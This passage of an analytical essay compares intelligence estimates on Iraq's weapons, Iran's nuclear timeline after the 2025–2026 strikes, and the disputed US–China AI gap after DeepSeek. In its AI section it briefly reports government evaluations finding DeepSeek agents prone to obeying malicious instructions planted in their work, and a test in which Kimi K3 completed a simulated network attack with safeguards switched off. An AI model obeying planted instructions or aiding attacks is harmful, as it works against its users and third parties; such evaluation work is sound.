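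The writer Thomas Powers replied that the size of the error was evidence of pressure, since an honest agency would not have been so confident with so little information. He also denied that other countries had agreed with the Americans. France's ambassador later said there had been no evidence of a secret programme, and Germany had warned the CIA about Curveball. This only partly weakens Jervis's comparison, because German intelligence officially stood by Curveball's reports throughout. Fulton Armstrong, who served on the National Intelligence Council at the time, also wrote to the magazine to say that the errors, in Commonweal's words, "weren't so innocent".

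Rovner makes the most detailed case for political pressure. He argues that British and American analysts were open about how little they knew until mid-2002, when both governments needed to persuade a doubtful public and the caveats began to disappear. Publishing the estimates made them harder to revise, because the agencies would have had to admit a mistake in public. When UN inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and found no active programmes, neither country's agencies seriously reconsidered. Rovner also describes a CIA officer who wanted to follow up reports from Iraq's foreign minister, a French source, that Iraq had no mobile biological factories. Colleagues told the officer that "it's not about intelligence anymore" but about regime change.

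The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Pillar concedes that without political pressure the weapons judgements would have differed in wording and emphasis, but not fundamentally. Jervis accepts that there was "politicization late in the day", when analysts saw that war was coming and stood aside. The timing supports both of them. The CIA had accepted Curveball's story by 2000 and adopted its theory about the tubes in 2001, well before the campaign for war. But the misleading public version of the estimate came in October 2002, and the failure to reconsider came even later. There is also some direct evidence that politics affected the estimate itself. An Energy Department analyst denied that anyone had pressured the department, but told the WMD Commission that it "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme.

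A calculation with invented numbers shows why the last months before the war mattered. Suppose an analyst in 2002 thought it 80% likely that Iraq had hidden weapons. If satellites and spies had a 30% chance of finding such weapons, their failure to do so should have lowered that probability only to about 74%. If inspectors on the ground then had a 70% chance and also found nothing, it should have fallen to about 46%. Jervis may therefore be right about the estimate of October 2002, but the case for war had become much weaker by March 2003.

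### Would the war have happened anyway?

The estimate probably did not cause the decision to invade. Congress, not the administration, had asked for the 2002 estimate. Pillar wrote, in an article that the Carnegie Endowment's *Pillar of Truth* (2006) singles out, that no one in the administration asked him for an assessment of Iraq until a year after the invasion.

In *The mother of all post-mortems* (2017), a review of Britain's Chilcot inquiry into the war, Jervis argues that Washington made the decision to invade, and that hot weather and the difficulty of keeping up political support determined the timing. Bush and Blair believed that Saddam would never really change, so they saw no way to disarm Iraq while he was in power. More inspections could have brought them closer to the truth but could never have proved that he had no banned weapons. The attacks of 11 September 2001 had also made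 both leaders less willing to accept a small chance of disaster, so Bush might still have gone to war if his analysts had said "probably" instead of "certainly".

However, Bush needed support, and the intelligence helped him get it. Congress authorised the use of force less than two weeks after it received the estimate. Powers thinks the administration needed an alarming document that only had to stay credible until that vote. Blair needed a legal justification, which depended on Iraq's failure to disarm, and Jervis thinks British backing did much to persuade the American public. More honest intelligence might have lost Bush some votes and possibly his main ally, but no one can know whether that would have stopped him. Historians also disagree about when he decided to invade. Melvyn Leffler's *Confronting Saddam Hussein* (2023) puts the decision later than many earlier accounts do.

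Formal models of preventive war usually assume that a government estimates a threat and then decides whether to attack. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, leaders seem to have at least partly made the decision before they had the estimate, which they then used to defend it. More accurate intelligence on a rival's AI project would do little to prevent a mistaken strike by a government that wanted to attack for other reasons.

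The agencies had also given a reason not to invade. They wrote in the *Key Judgments* that Saddam appeared to be holding back from attacking the United States, but would probably try to attack if he feared a strike that threatened his regime. Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* (2012) quotes Pillar's later argument that anyone who read this would have seen the case for war "stood on its head". Two generations earlier, the belief that the Soviet Union could destroy American cities had been a strong reason not to attack it. American leaders believed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but they thought it could do far less damage, and they invaded.

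## Iran, 2025 and 2026: strikes on a disputed estimate of how close a rival was

On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme, which it said was close to producing a bomb. On 22 June the United States joined the attack, bombing nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. After a ceasefire, Israel and the United States attacked Iran again in February 2026. The invaders of Iraq had been wrong about whether the weapons existed, but in Iran UN inspectors had measured the uranium that caused the alarm, and the attackers accepted their figures. Governments disagreed instead about how far Iran still was from a weapon and whether it had decided to build one.

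### Uranium, a weapon and a decision

Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in a bomb, and centrifuges increase that share. Iran's power reactor at Bushehr runs on uranium enriched to 4.5%, while weapons generally use about 90%. By 2025 Iran had a large stock at 60%, which is a short step from 90% because most of the enrichment work is done by that point. "Breakout time" is the time a country would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. *Disruption or Dismantlement*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts that amount at about 25 kilograms.

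Breakout time leaves out the work of building the weapon. Engineers still have to turn the uranium into metal parts and surround them with explosives that go off at exactly the right moment. A crude device is easier to make than a warhead that fits on a missile and survives the flight.

A government can also have the uranium and skills to build a bomb and choose not to. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but weapons research needs only small teams and is easier to hide. A few leaders can decide in private whether to build one.

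### What each side said

On 25 March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, told senators that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not authorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. But she also called Iran's stock of enriched uranium unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons (Gabbard, 2025, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement for the SSCI As Prepared*).

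Fortune (2025) reported that, by the IAEA's count, Iran had 408.6 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% on 17 May, almost 50% more than in February. By the time Israel attacked, the agency's estimate was 440.9 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Iran said its programme was peaceful, although no other member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons had ever enriched uranium to 60%.

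Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, used much the same figures in *Operation Rising Lion* (2025), his speech announcing the attack. He said that Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs and had taken new steps in recent months to turn it into a weapon. Israeli ambassador Daniel Meron called the attack the "last window of opportunity" to stop Iran from getting the bomb (*Statement by Ambassador Daniel Meron*).

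*Israel Built Its Case for War with Iran on New Intelligence* (Ward, Seligman and Volz, 2025) reports that Israel showed the Americans some of its evidence before attacking, including intelligence about research on an explosive triggering system, but American officials doubted that this amounted to a decision to build a bomb. CSIS adds that Israel and the United States had reportedly detected suspicious computer modelling and explosives tests by March 2024, and a team of scientists looking for a quicker route to a crude weapon by February 2025. American agencies had also quietly stopped saying in their annual reports that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable device. Gabbard's statement that Iran was "not building" a weapon was therefore narrower than it sounded, because it did not rule out research that would help Iran build one.

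### The same uranium, different deadlines

The published estimates of how long Iran needed ranged from days to years. Those below come from Netanyahu's speech, CSIS, Just Security's *Why War?*, CBS News' *One U.S. report assessed Iran was 3 to 8 months from nuclear* and Lillis and Cohen (2025), in *Israel says Iran was racing toward a bomb*:

| Who made the estimate | What Iran would have | Time needed |
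|---|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), May 2025 | Weapons-grade uranium for one bomb | Probably less than a week |
| General Michael Kurilla, US Central Command, June 2025 | Weapons-grade uranium for ten bombs | Three weeks |
| Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service | A crude nuclear device | 15 days |
| US intelligence summary for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, 21 June 2025 | A nuclear device, if nothing delayed the work | Three to eight months |
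| Netanyahu, 13 June 2025 | A nuclear weapon | A few months to a year |
| US intelligence agencies | A weapon it could deliver to a target | At least three months (CSIS) or up to three years (Lillis and Cohen) |

Most of these figures are compatible because they refer to different milestones. Netanyahu's public deadline was no shorter than the one American officers received eight days later. The clearest conflict is between Mossad's estimate of 15 days for a crude device and the American estimate of several months.

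Similar confusion could easily arise over AI. Two governments could agree on how many chips a laboratory owns while one assessed how close it was to automating AI research and the other how close it was to a usable weapon. They would also have no equivalent of the 25 kilograms, since nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take.

The more important dispute was over Iran's intentions. Netanyahu said it was "absolutely clear" that Iran was secretly working to turn its uranium into a weapon. The American summary issued on 21 June, the day President Trump ordered the strikes, still reported no sign that Iran had decided to do so.

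Some American officials thought it hardly mattered whether Iran had decided to build a bomb. John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, compared Iran to a football team that had marched 99 yards and surely meant to score. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called it "irrelevant" whether Khamenei had given the order. Their argument has some force, because a government that waits for proof of a decision may get it too late. IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks on highly enriched uranium, but the DIA thought Iran could make enough weapons-grade material for a bomb in less than a week, so the uranium could have been gone by the time inspectors arrived.

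But Iran might have stopped just short of a weapon on purpose, to gain bargaining power or to keep the option for later. If capability counts as proof of intention, no evidence of restraint can change the conclusion. Iran would also have needed months after breakout to finish a weapon, which would have left other states some time to respond, though they might not have known where the uranium was.

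Israel was less willing to accept this risk. CSIS attributes this partly to Israel's failure to foresee the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, after which Israeli intelligence services favoured early warning over conclusive proof. Israeli analysts also believed that Iran wanted a bomb more urgently because Israel had badly weakened Iran's ally Hezbollah. US Central Command, which would have had to fight a war with Iran, was more pessimistic than the US civilian agencies.

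Israel had another reason to attack besides the nuclear estimate. Just Security reports that Israel expected Iran's ballistic missile arsenal to grow from about 2,500 to 8,000 within two years. By mid-February, a month before Gabbard testified, the US military had drafted options for striking the nuclear sites.

When reporters asked Trump in June about Gabbard's March testimony, he said, "I don't care what she said," and that Iran had been very close to a bomb. Gabbard then said that Iran could produce a weapon "within weeks to months" if it decided to finish one. Her two statements could both be true, since the first described what Iran was doing and the second described what it could do, but many people took the second as a reversal.

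Public evidence still does not establish whether Iran had begun to build a bomb by June 2025. This makes it hard to call the Israeli judgement a false positive as confidently as the one about Iraq.

### How much damage the strikes did

Trump said the American strikes had "completely and totally obliterated" Iran's enrichment sites. Within days, journalists learned of a DIA assessment that the strikes had delayed the programme by only a few months. Officials who described the assessment said the enriched uranium had survived and the centrifuges were largely intact, according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*. The DIA had low confidence in this early assessment. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought it "extremely unlikely" that machines as delicate as centrifuges had survived at the three sites.

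The CIA soon published a much more favourable account. *Statement from Director John Ratcliffe about Intelligence on Iran's Nuclear Program* (Ratcliffe, 2025) cited new intelligence that several key facilities were destroyed and that Iran would need years to rebuild them. On 2 July the Pentagon estimated that Iran's nuclear programme had been delayed by one to two years, "probably closer to two years". The Algemeiner's *Iranian Nuclear Program Degraded by Up to Two Years, Pentagon Says* (2025) noted that the Pentagon's spokesman gave no evidence for this estimate.

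The CIA and the DIA were partly answering different questions. Rebuilding Natanz and Fordow might well take years, but Iran could make a bomb without rebuilding either if it had kept enough uranium and had centrifuges elsewhere. CSIS worked through two possibilities, assuming in both that Iran had thousands of centrifuges in storage:

- If Iran could still reach all of its 60% uranium, it would need roughly one to three months to make enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. Most of that time would go on installing centrifuges, since the enrichment itself would take only five to ten days.
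- If the strikes had destroyed or buried its more highly enriched uranium, Iran would have to start again from material at 2 to 5%, and would need at least six to twelve months.

The fate of a few hundred kilograms of uranium therefore mattered more than the state of the buildings. Vice President JD Vance first suggested that Iran had moved the stock, but other American officials later said it was still at the sites when they were bombed. Israeli officials thought it was buried. Iran's foreign minister had told Grossi on 13 June that Iran was taking "special measures" to protect its nuclear material, which Grossi took to mean moving it.

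Before the June war, American agencies thought Iran could make the uranium and build a bomb in about three to six months. After the war, they settled on nine months to a year. Both estimates come from anonymous officials quoted in Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*. They imply a delay of around half a year, which is closer to the DIA's first impression than to the Pentagon's two years.

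### What inspectors could no longer see

The IAEA stopped its inspections when the bombing began and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of June. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation. In September the two sides agreed on steps towards resuming inspections, but Iran ended the agreement in November.

A year after the first attacks, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reported that the agency could no longer give any information on the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium, and could not say whether Iran had stopped enriching. The agency estimated that Iran had held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% on 13 June 2025, of which it had verified 432.9 kilograms. Iran had also shut inspectors out of sites that had not been bombed. Of Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities, inspectors had recently visited only those at the Bushehr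 power plant.

The agency calls this a loss of "continuity of knowledge". Inspectors normally keep an unbroken record of nuclear material, so they notice if some goes missing. If they returned and found 400 kilograms, they would struggle to tell whether bombs had destroyed the other 40 or Iran had hidden them.

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June but cancelled when Israel attacked that day. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). One more day of inspections might have given the attackers the plant's location and a description of it.

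The strikes were only one cause of this ignorance. Iran had denied inspectors access to its centrifuge workshops since February 2021, so even before the war nobody outside the country knew how many centrifuges it had. Iran also chose to keep inspectors out afterwards. Israel and the United States have their own spies and satellites, and Israeli agents reportedly visited Fordow after the bombing. The attackers may have learned much about the damage to known sites while losing track of the material they most wanted to find.

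Iran said in November 2026 that it would not discuss monitoring while Trump was threatening its nuclear facilities (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). This complicates MAIM, in which Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals both to threaten sabotage and to accept inspections. A state that expects an attack has reason to fear that inspectors will help the attacker choose targets.

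### The renewed war

On 27 February 2026, the day before the second war began, the IAEA reported regular vehicle movements near the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. Inspectors had only commercial satellite photographs and did not know what the vehicles were doing. Iran could have been recovering uranium or protecting the tunnels against another attack.

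Some American officials claimed before the war that Iran was weeks from a nuclear weapon, according to Global News. On 4 March Trump told congressional leaders that Iran would have had one if the United States had not struck within two weeks. Netanyahu's explanation, quoted by the advocacy site United with Israel, was that Iran wanted to move nuclear and missile production too deep under a mountain for American bombers to reach. His claim was about how long a strike would remain possible, and it could have been true even if Iran was years from a bomb.

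American intelligence did not support the two-week claim. In written testimony for a Senate hearing on 18 March, Gabbard said that Iran had made no effort since June 2025 to rebuild its enrichment capability, but she left this out when she spoke. When a senator suggested that she had omitted it because it contradicted the president, she replied that she had been short of time (Hall and Schneid, 2026, *Gabbard Says Iran Did Not Rebuild Nuclear Program After 2025 Strikes*). Grossi had said on 3 March that the IAEA had no evidence that Iran was building a bomb.

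The version she read aloud gave a different impression. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, Gabbard (2026) said that before the war Iran had been "trying to recover" from the damage to its nuclear infrastructure. According to Al-Monitor (2026), she also told the senators that Iran still intended to rebuild its enrichment programme. Iran could have intended to rebuild without having rebuilt anything, but someone who heard only the spoken statement could easily have thought that work was under way.

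In May 2026, after two months of war, American agencies still estimated that Iran would need nine months to a year to build a bomb. The attackers' own intelligence therefore contradicted the two-week claim, which was a false positive if the agencies were right. The new strikes had apparently done little to lengthen the timeline. The Americans had concentrated on conventional forces, and few large, easily destroyed nuclear targets remained. Eric Brewer, who used to lead American intelligence assessments of Iran's programme, said that as far as anyone knew, Iran still had all its nuclear material, probably in sites too deep for American bombs.

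The true timeline could be longer. Israel had killed many of Iran's leading nuclear scientists, and David Albright, a former UN inspector, thinks the killings have made it much less certain that Iran could build a working bomb. The timeline could also be shorter if Iran has a hidden enrichment plant.

Iran's intentions have also become harder to judge. During the June 2025 war, some American officials worried that the attacks would push Iran to seek a nuclear weapon, which they believed it had not yet decided to build. American estimates had long relied on what Khamenei had authorised, and he was killed on the first day of the second war.

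## DeepSeek and the disputed size of the American lead

On 27 January 2025 the American chip maker Nvidia lost about $589 billion of its market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company in stock-market history. Investors were alarmed by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose new model appeared to match the best American one at a fraction of the price. Many Americans had wrongly assumed that Chinese developers were years behind, and some now wrongly concluded that they had caught up. Almost two years later, experts still gave very different figures for the American lead. Unlike the work in Iran that governments had argued about, which nobody outside could see, DeepSeek's models were available for anyone to download and test.

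### What DeepSeek had already published

Liang Wenfeng, who ran the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, founded DeepSeek in 2023. The company gave away its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and published papers explaining how it had built the models. Its V2 model of May 2024 was so cheap to run that it started a price war among Chinese AI companies. V2 already had the two main features that later made DeepSeek famous for efficiency. It used only a small part of its weights for each word, and it stored its working memory of a text in compressed form. In November 2024 DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering.

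V3 followed on 26 December 2024 and came close to the leading American general-purpose models on many tests. DeepSeek then trained it further on mathematics and programming problems, rewarding answers that a computer could confirm were right, and released the result, R1, on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8% on a hard American school mathematics competition, compared with 79.2% for o1, OpenAI's best reasoning model then on sale. DeepSeek charged less than a twentieth of OpenAI's price for the same amount of text.

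Across a wider range of tests, R1 was close behind o1, an American model that OpenAI had released one month earlier. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one score, which is 139 for R1 and 143 for o1. OpenAI's o1-mini, released four months before R1, scores 137.

The market fell a month after V3 appeared, although V3's low training cost had been public since its release. Dario Amodei, chief executive of DeepSeek's American rival Anthropic, wrote that V3 was the real innovation and that his company had noticed it when it came out. By late January DeepSeek's app had topped Apple's American download chart, and people who did not read technical papers began to pay attention.

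President Trump called the news a wake-up call. There is no good public evidence on whether American intelligence agencies had warned the government beforehand. They may have done so in secret, and a leader's surprise would not prove otherwise, since a report on a small Chinese company might never have reached him. Public information would have been enough for a warning, so the episode shows that a country can overlook a project in plain view, but it is weak evidence of how well the agencies can follow a hidden one.

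### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek's technical report on V3 gave a training cost of $5.576 million. The company calculated this by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which would take about 57 days to run for that many hours in total.

A rough check suggests that DeepSeek reported the number of chip-hours honestly. Training a model takes about six operations per active parameter (an adjustable number in use at one time) for each token, or piece of text. V3 had 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so it needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 3.4 × 10²⁴. To finish in the reported time, each chip had to do about 340 trillion operations a second. That is roughly a third of an H800's top speed in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, and DeepSeek did much of the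 work in faster 8-bit arithmetic.

But the sum covered only V3's final training and, as the report noted, excluded earlier research and trial runs. It also left out wages, data, the price of the chips and everything DeepSeek later spent on R1. In September 2025 the company wrote in *Nature* that the extra training for R1 had cost $294,000, again counting only chip time.

The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the same generation, including weaker versions made for China, and that the servers had cost about $1.6 billion. DeepSeek has never published accounts that would confirm this. The estimate is nearly 300 times the famous figure, but both could be correct, because the famous figure covers only the use of part of the laboratory's equipment for two months.

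Much of the alarm came from comparing the $5.6 million with the billions that American companies were spending on data centres. A fairer comparison is with the final training run of a single American model, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Amodei said had cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

### Had export controls failed?

The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the rules, but American officials banned it a year later. Many commentators concluded from R1 that the controls had failed. They argued that China had built an excellent model with inferior chips, and that the shortage might have pushed its engineers to find better methods.

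Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3 was roughly in line with the existing trend. He thought the cost of training a model of a given quality fell by about a factor of four each year, so matching the leading American models a year later should cost a quarter as much. V3 was also somewhat worse than those models, which he thought accounted for another factor of two, so it would normally cost an eighth as much. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost $40 million, for example, V3 should have cost $5 million.

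Amodei had a stake in this conclusion, because he ran a competitor and wanted stricter controls. But Epoch AI's estimates support his arithmetic. Epoch puts V3's training compute at about an eighth of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, although it marks the Sonnet figure as speculative.

Amodei also argued that DeepSeek's chips did not prove that export controls had failed. Some had been legal to sell, some had reached China before the bans, and others had probably been smuggled. Liang had said in 2024 that money had never been a problem for his company, but the ban on advanced chips was. V3 shows that the controls did not stop China from training a strong model, but nobody can observe what DeepSeek would have built with all the chips it wanted.

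Even if V3 was on trend, anyone who had thought China was far behind had to reconsider. Amodei accepted that it was new for a Chinese company to be the first to demonstrate the expected savings. In China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), Zhang Yaqin, who heads an AI institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says Chinese models were two to three years behind before DeepSeek and two to three months behind afterwards. Every gap Epoch has measured since 2023 has been 14 months or less, so part of the sudden change Zhang describes was probably a change in what people believed.

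### American tests of Chinese models

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published the first official American evaluation in September 2025, comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The best American model beat DeepSeek's V3.1 on almost every test and solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were also 12 times as likely as those built on American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind".

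His department was supposed to promote American AI, which is a reason for caution. But CAISI has since published findings less welcome in Washington. In its November 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, CAISI found that China had a growing number of strong developers. The 2025 DeepSeek evaluation had found a comparable American model 35% cheaper to use, but by the following spring DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven tests.

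That spring, CAISI (2026) judged that DeepSeek's new V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own results implied about two months. Most of the difference came from the choice of tests:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | OpenAI GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Three mathematics competitions | 96 to 97% | 96 to 100% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 96% |
| Abstract puzzles, mostly secret | 46% | 79% |
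| Translating software into another programming language, secret | 44% | 78% |
| Hacking challenges | 32% | 71% |

Someone who saw only the mathematics results would think the two countries were nearly level. Developers can more easily train their models for public tests than for secret ones, either deliberately or because the public questions appear in their training data. The secret tests may also measure skills that Chinese developers have neglected. CAISI committed to its list of tests before it saw the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. These steps make deliberate bias unlikely, though an American agency still decided which skills to measure.

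When DeepSeek released V4, it acknowledged a gap of three to six months, according to The Cipher Brief. It could have interpreted its results more favorably.

### Six months, nine months or 3%

The argument grew louder in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. The model beat its American rivals at designing web pages, and Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) judged that it had "all but erased" the American lead. That autumn several different figures were in circulation. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told a Harvard audience that the United States was about six months ahead, as The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026) reported. China Daily gave the gap as about 3%. In November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, raised the prospect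 of a gap of up to nine months. With Epoch's average, the figures compare as follows:

| Estimate | Source | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 months | Sullivan | One expert's judgement of the overall lead |
| 7 months | Epoch AI | The average delay since 2023 before a Chinese model matched an American one |
| Up to 9 months | Ahmed | How far behind Chinese models may fall |
| About 3% | China Daily | The difference between two top scores on one set of tests |

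Sullivan's estimate of roughly six months rested mainly on America's better access to chips. He said China makes only about 4% as many as Nvidia, but smuggling and the use of computers abroad bring its effective share closer to 40%. By those figures, an analyst who counted only Chinese production would underestimate China's access to chips by a factor of ten. Ylli Bajraktari, who runs a think tank on technological competition, agreed on the same stage that the Americans were ahead but called the race increasingly "neck and neck".

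**Epoch's seven months.** Epoch uses a method that psychologists developed for exams. In the simple version that CAISI uses, each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A computer finds the model abilities and test difficulties that best fit all the known results, which puts models on one scale even if they took different tests. Analysts can then see when an American model first reached the level of the newest Chinese one. Epoch's delays range from 4 to 14 months, so its seven-month average describes the whole period since 2023, not any particular week in 2026.

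China Daily's 3% figure came from Bloomberg Intelligence, which compared scores on the LiveBench benchmark. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and the best Anthropic model 83.4, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026). The difference is 2.3 points, or 2.8% of the higher score. Bloomberg had put the gap at 15% earlier in the year and 9% in May. But scores cannot exceed 100, so the best models bunch together near the top, and DeepSeek's model lost 14% more points than Anthropic's. Only three of the top 15 models on the list were Chinese.

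The same DeepSeek model, China's best on the previous scale, looks much weaker on another well-known one. 24/7 Wall St.'s *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats the 1.6T Pro model* (2026) reported that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave the model 40 points in September. The best American model had 58 on that index in late October, a gap of about 30%. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro was only three points behind the leader, according to 박's *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (2026).

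Ahmed's figure of nine months is an upper limit on a possible future gap. It rests on the expectation that export controls, China's still-developing chip industry and a crackdown on copying American models will slow Chinese developers. It could be right even if Sullivan's figure of six months accurately described the gap in October.

Estimates of the American lead can also vary by benchmark, even for the same model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous writer scaling01 (2026), puts Kimi K3 about a month and a half behind American models on the Artificial Analysis index, but about five months behind on Epoch's scale, based on a preliminary score. Well over half the weight in the Artificial Analysis index goes to agent tasks and short programming problems, and Kimi K3 is especially good at programming.

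Those figures measure how long ago American models were at China's present level. Another measure is how long China will take to reach the present American level. Extending the trends on Epoch's scale, scaling01 expected Chinese models to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, by March 2027, a delay of 11 months with a plausible range of about 9 to 14. A government that wanted to know how long it could keep an advantage would need this second figure, although it is less certain because it is a forecast.

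How much a lead of a few months matters also depends on how fast AI is progressing. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that since January the best models with public weights, many of them Chinese, had been on average four months and eight points behind the best closed ones. Leading models had earlier been improving by about 14 points a year, and at that pace eight points would have taken almost seven months. When the leaders speed up, a follower can be fewer months behind but just as far behind in ability. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an extreme case in which research goes ten times faster. Six months would then contain five years of progress at the old pace, and the difference between a two-month lead and a nine-month lead would be enormous.

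The gap also varies by subject. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found leading open models 4 to 7 months behind on hacking skills in 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Kimi K3 did worse at hacking than its general scores suggested. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model had 41 chances to turn a software flaw into full control of a program and failed every time, while the best American models succeeded about 20 times.

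Yet 박 reported that a DeepSeek model came second on Artificial Analysis's hacking index in October. Chinese models may have improved quickly, or the two tests may measure different skills. The testing rules could also explain some of the difference. The British and American testers had switched off the safeguards that make American models refuse to help with hacking, but the public gets the models with those safeguards on. A public ranking could therefore underrate American models, which may refuse tasks they can do.

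### How much of China's progress is copied

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer can ask a rival's model huge numbers of questions and train its own to answer the same way, or have the stronger model grade the weaker one's work. Days after R1 appeared, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek later wrote in *Nature* that it had not deliberately trained V3 on OpenAI's answers, but that the web pages it used contained many of them, so the model might have learned from them indirectly.

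Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has since accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, according to The Decoder. CNAS (2026) describes unauthorised distillation as one way Chinese companies make up for their shortage of chips. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) warns that an adversary can learn from the public models on which American military systems are built without breaking into the Pentagon.

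Chinese companies probably do some distillation, but nobody outside them knows how much it contributes. The Decoder sees Kimi K3's poor hacking results as support for the distillation charge against Moonshot. American companies restrict what their models will do in hacking, so a company copying those models would have less to copy. But Moonshot could also have got these results by working mainly on programming and web design, which sell better.

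Scaling01 found that since about the autumn of 2025 the leading Chinese companies had been improving faster on the Artificial Analysis index than the American ones, although the Americans had more chips and data. Distillation would explain this. But it is also easier to repeat an advance than to make it first, and Chinese companies may have worked hardest on the skills that popular tests reward. Scaling01 also looked only at the fastest-growing Chinese developers, and concedes that this is not a good way to date the distillation.

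If American companies block distillation and the gap then widens, that will be better evidence. It will still be hard to interpret, because tighter export controls could widen the gap at the same time.

How much a Chinese model depends on distillation affects how an outsider should read its scores. A company that relies on copying may be less able to advance by itself than its results suggest. A speaker in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* pointed out that distillation keeps the copier behind the leader. An American agency that ignored distillation might therefore worry too much about an independent Chinese breakthrough. But an agency that attributed everything to copying could miss original work, such as DeepSeek's efficient designs. One that judged Chinese progress only by counting chips would miss whatever China had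 gained by distillation.

### A new missile gap?

In October 2026 some Americans wanted to slow down, or "pace", the development of the most powerful AI. Opponents answered that China would then win the race. Vagle (2026) argues in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* that this answer misjudges China's capabilities, and compares this fear to the missile gap of the late 1950s.

The fear of losing the AI race resembles the fear of a missile gap in one important way, because both are predictions about what a rival will have in a few years. Evidence that China is close behind today does not prove that it is about to overtake the United States. Epoch finds that every leading model since 2023 has been American, and scaling01's trend lines for the two countries on Epoch's scale never cross. Companies that wanted government support also helped spread the idea of a race, as Transformer's *How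 Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes.

In other ways the two cases differ. American analysts in 1958 had found no Soviet missile bases, while anyone can test the latest Chinese models, except any still unreleased. Today's estimates are also much closer together. Two months and nine months are both short gaps, whereas forecasts of Soviet missiles ran to hundreds when there were only a few launchers.

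Vagle's opponents can also point out that he needs to show that China would stay behind if the Americans slowed down, not only that it is behind now. On scaling01's projection, if American developers had stopped with Mythos Preview in April 2026, Chinese models would catch up within a year. A milder slowdown would shrink the lead by less. And if Chinese companies depend heavily on distillation, they would slow down too, since they would have no newer models to copy. The disputed question of how much Chinese progress comes from copying therefore matters as much to Vagle's argument as the size of the gap.

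Others think that Americans still underestimate the threat because they focus too much on who is ahead. The CNAS report *Red Lines* argues for judging Chinese systems by what they can do, whatever the size of the gap. A Chinese model that can help someone attack a power company is dangerous even if an American model is better. The Stanford speaker similarly argued that Chinese models will in time pass the same dangerous thresholds, even if the gap stays at six to nine months.

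There is some evidence for this view. In the joint British and American test, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not block the attempts. The best American models succeeded in six or seven out of ten. The simulated network had no defenders, so the result does not mean that Kimi K3 could defeat a well-protected target. But nobody can take back a model's weights once its developer has published them.

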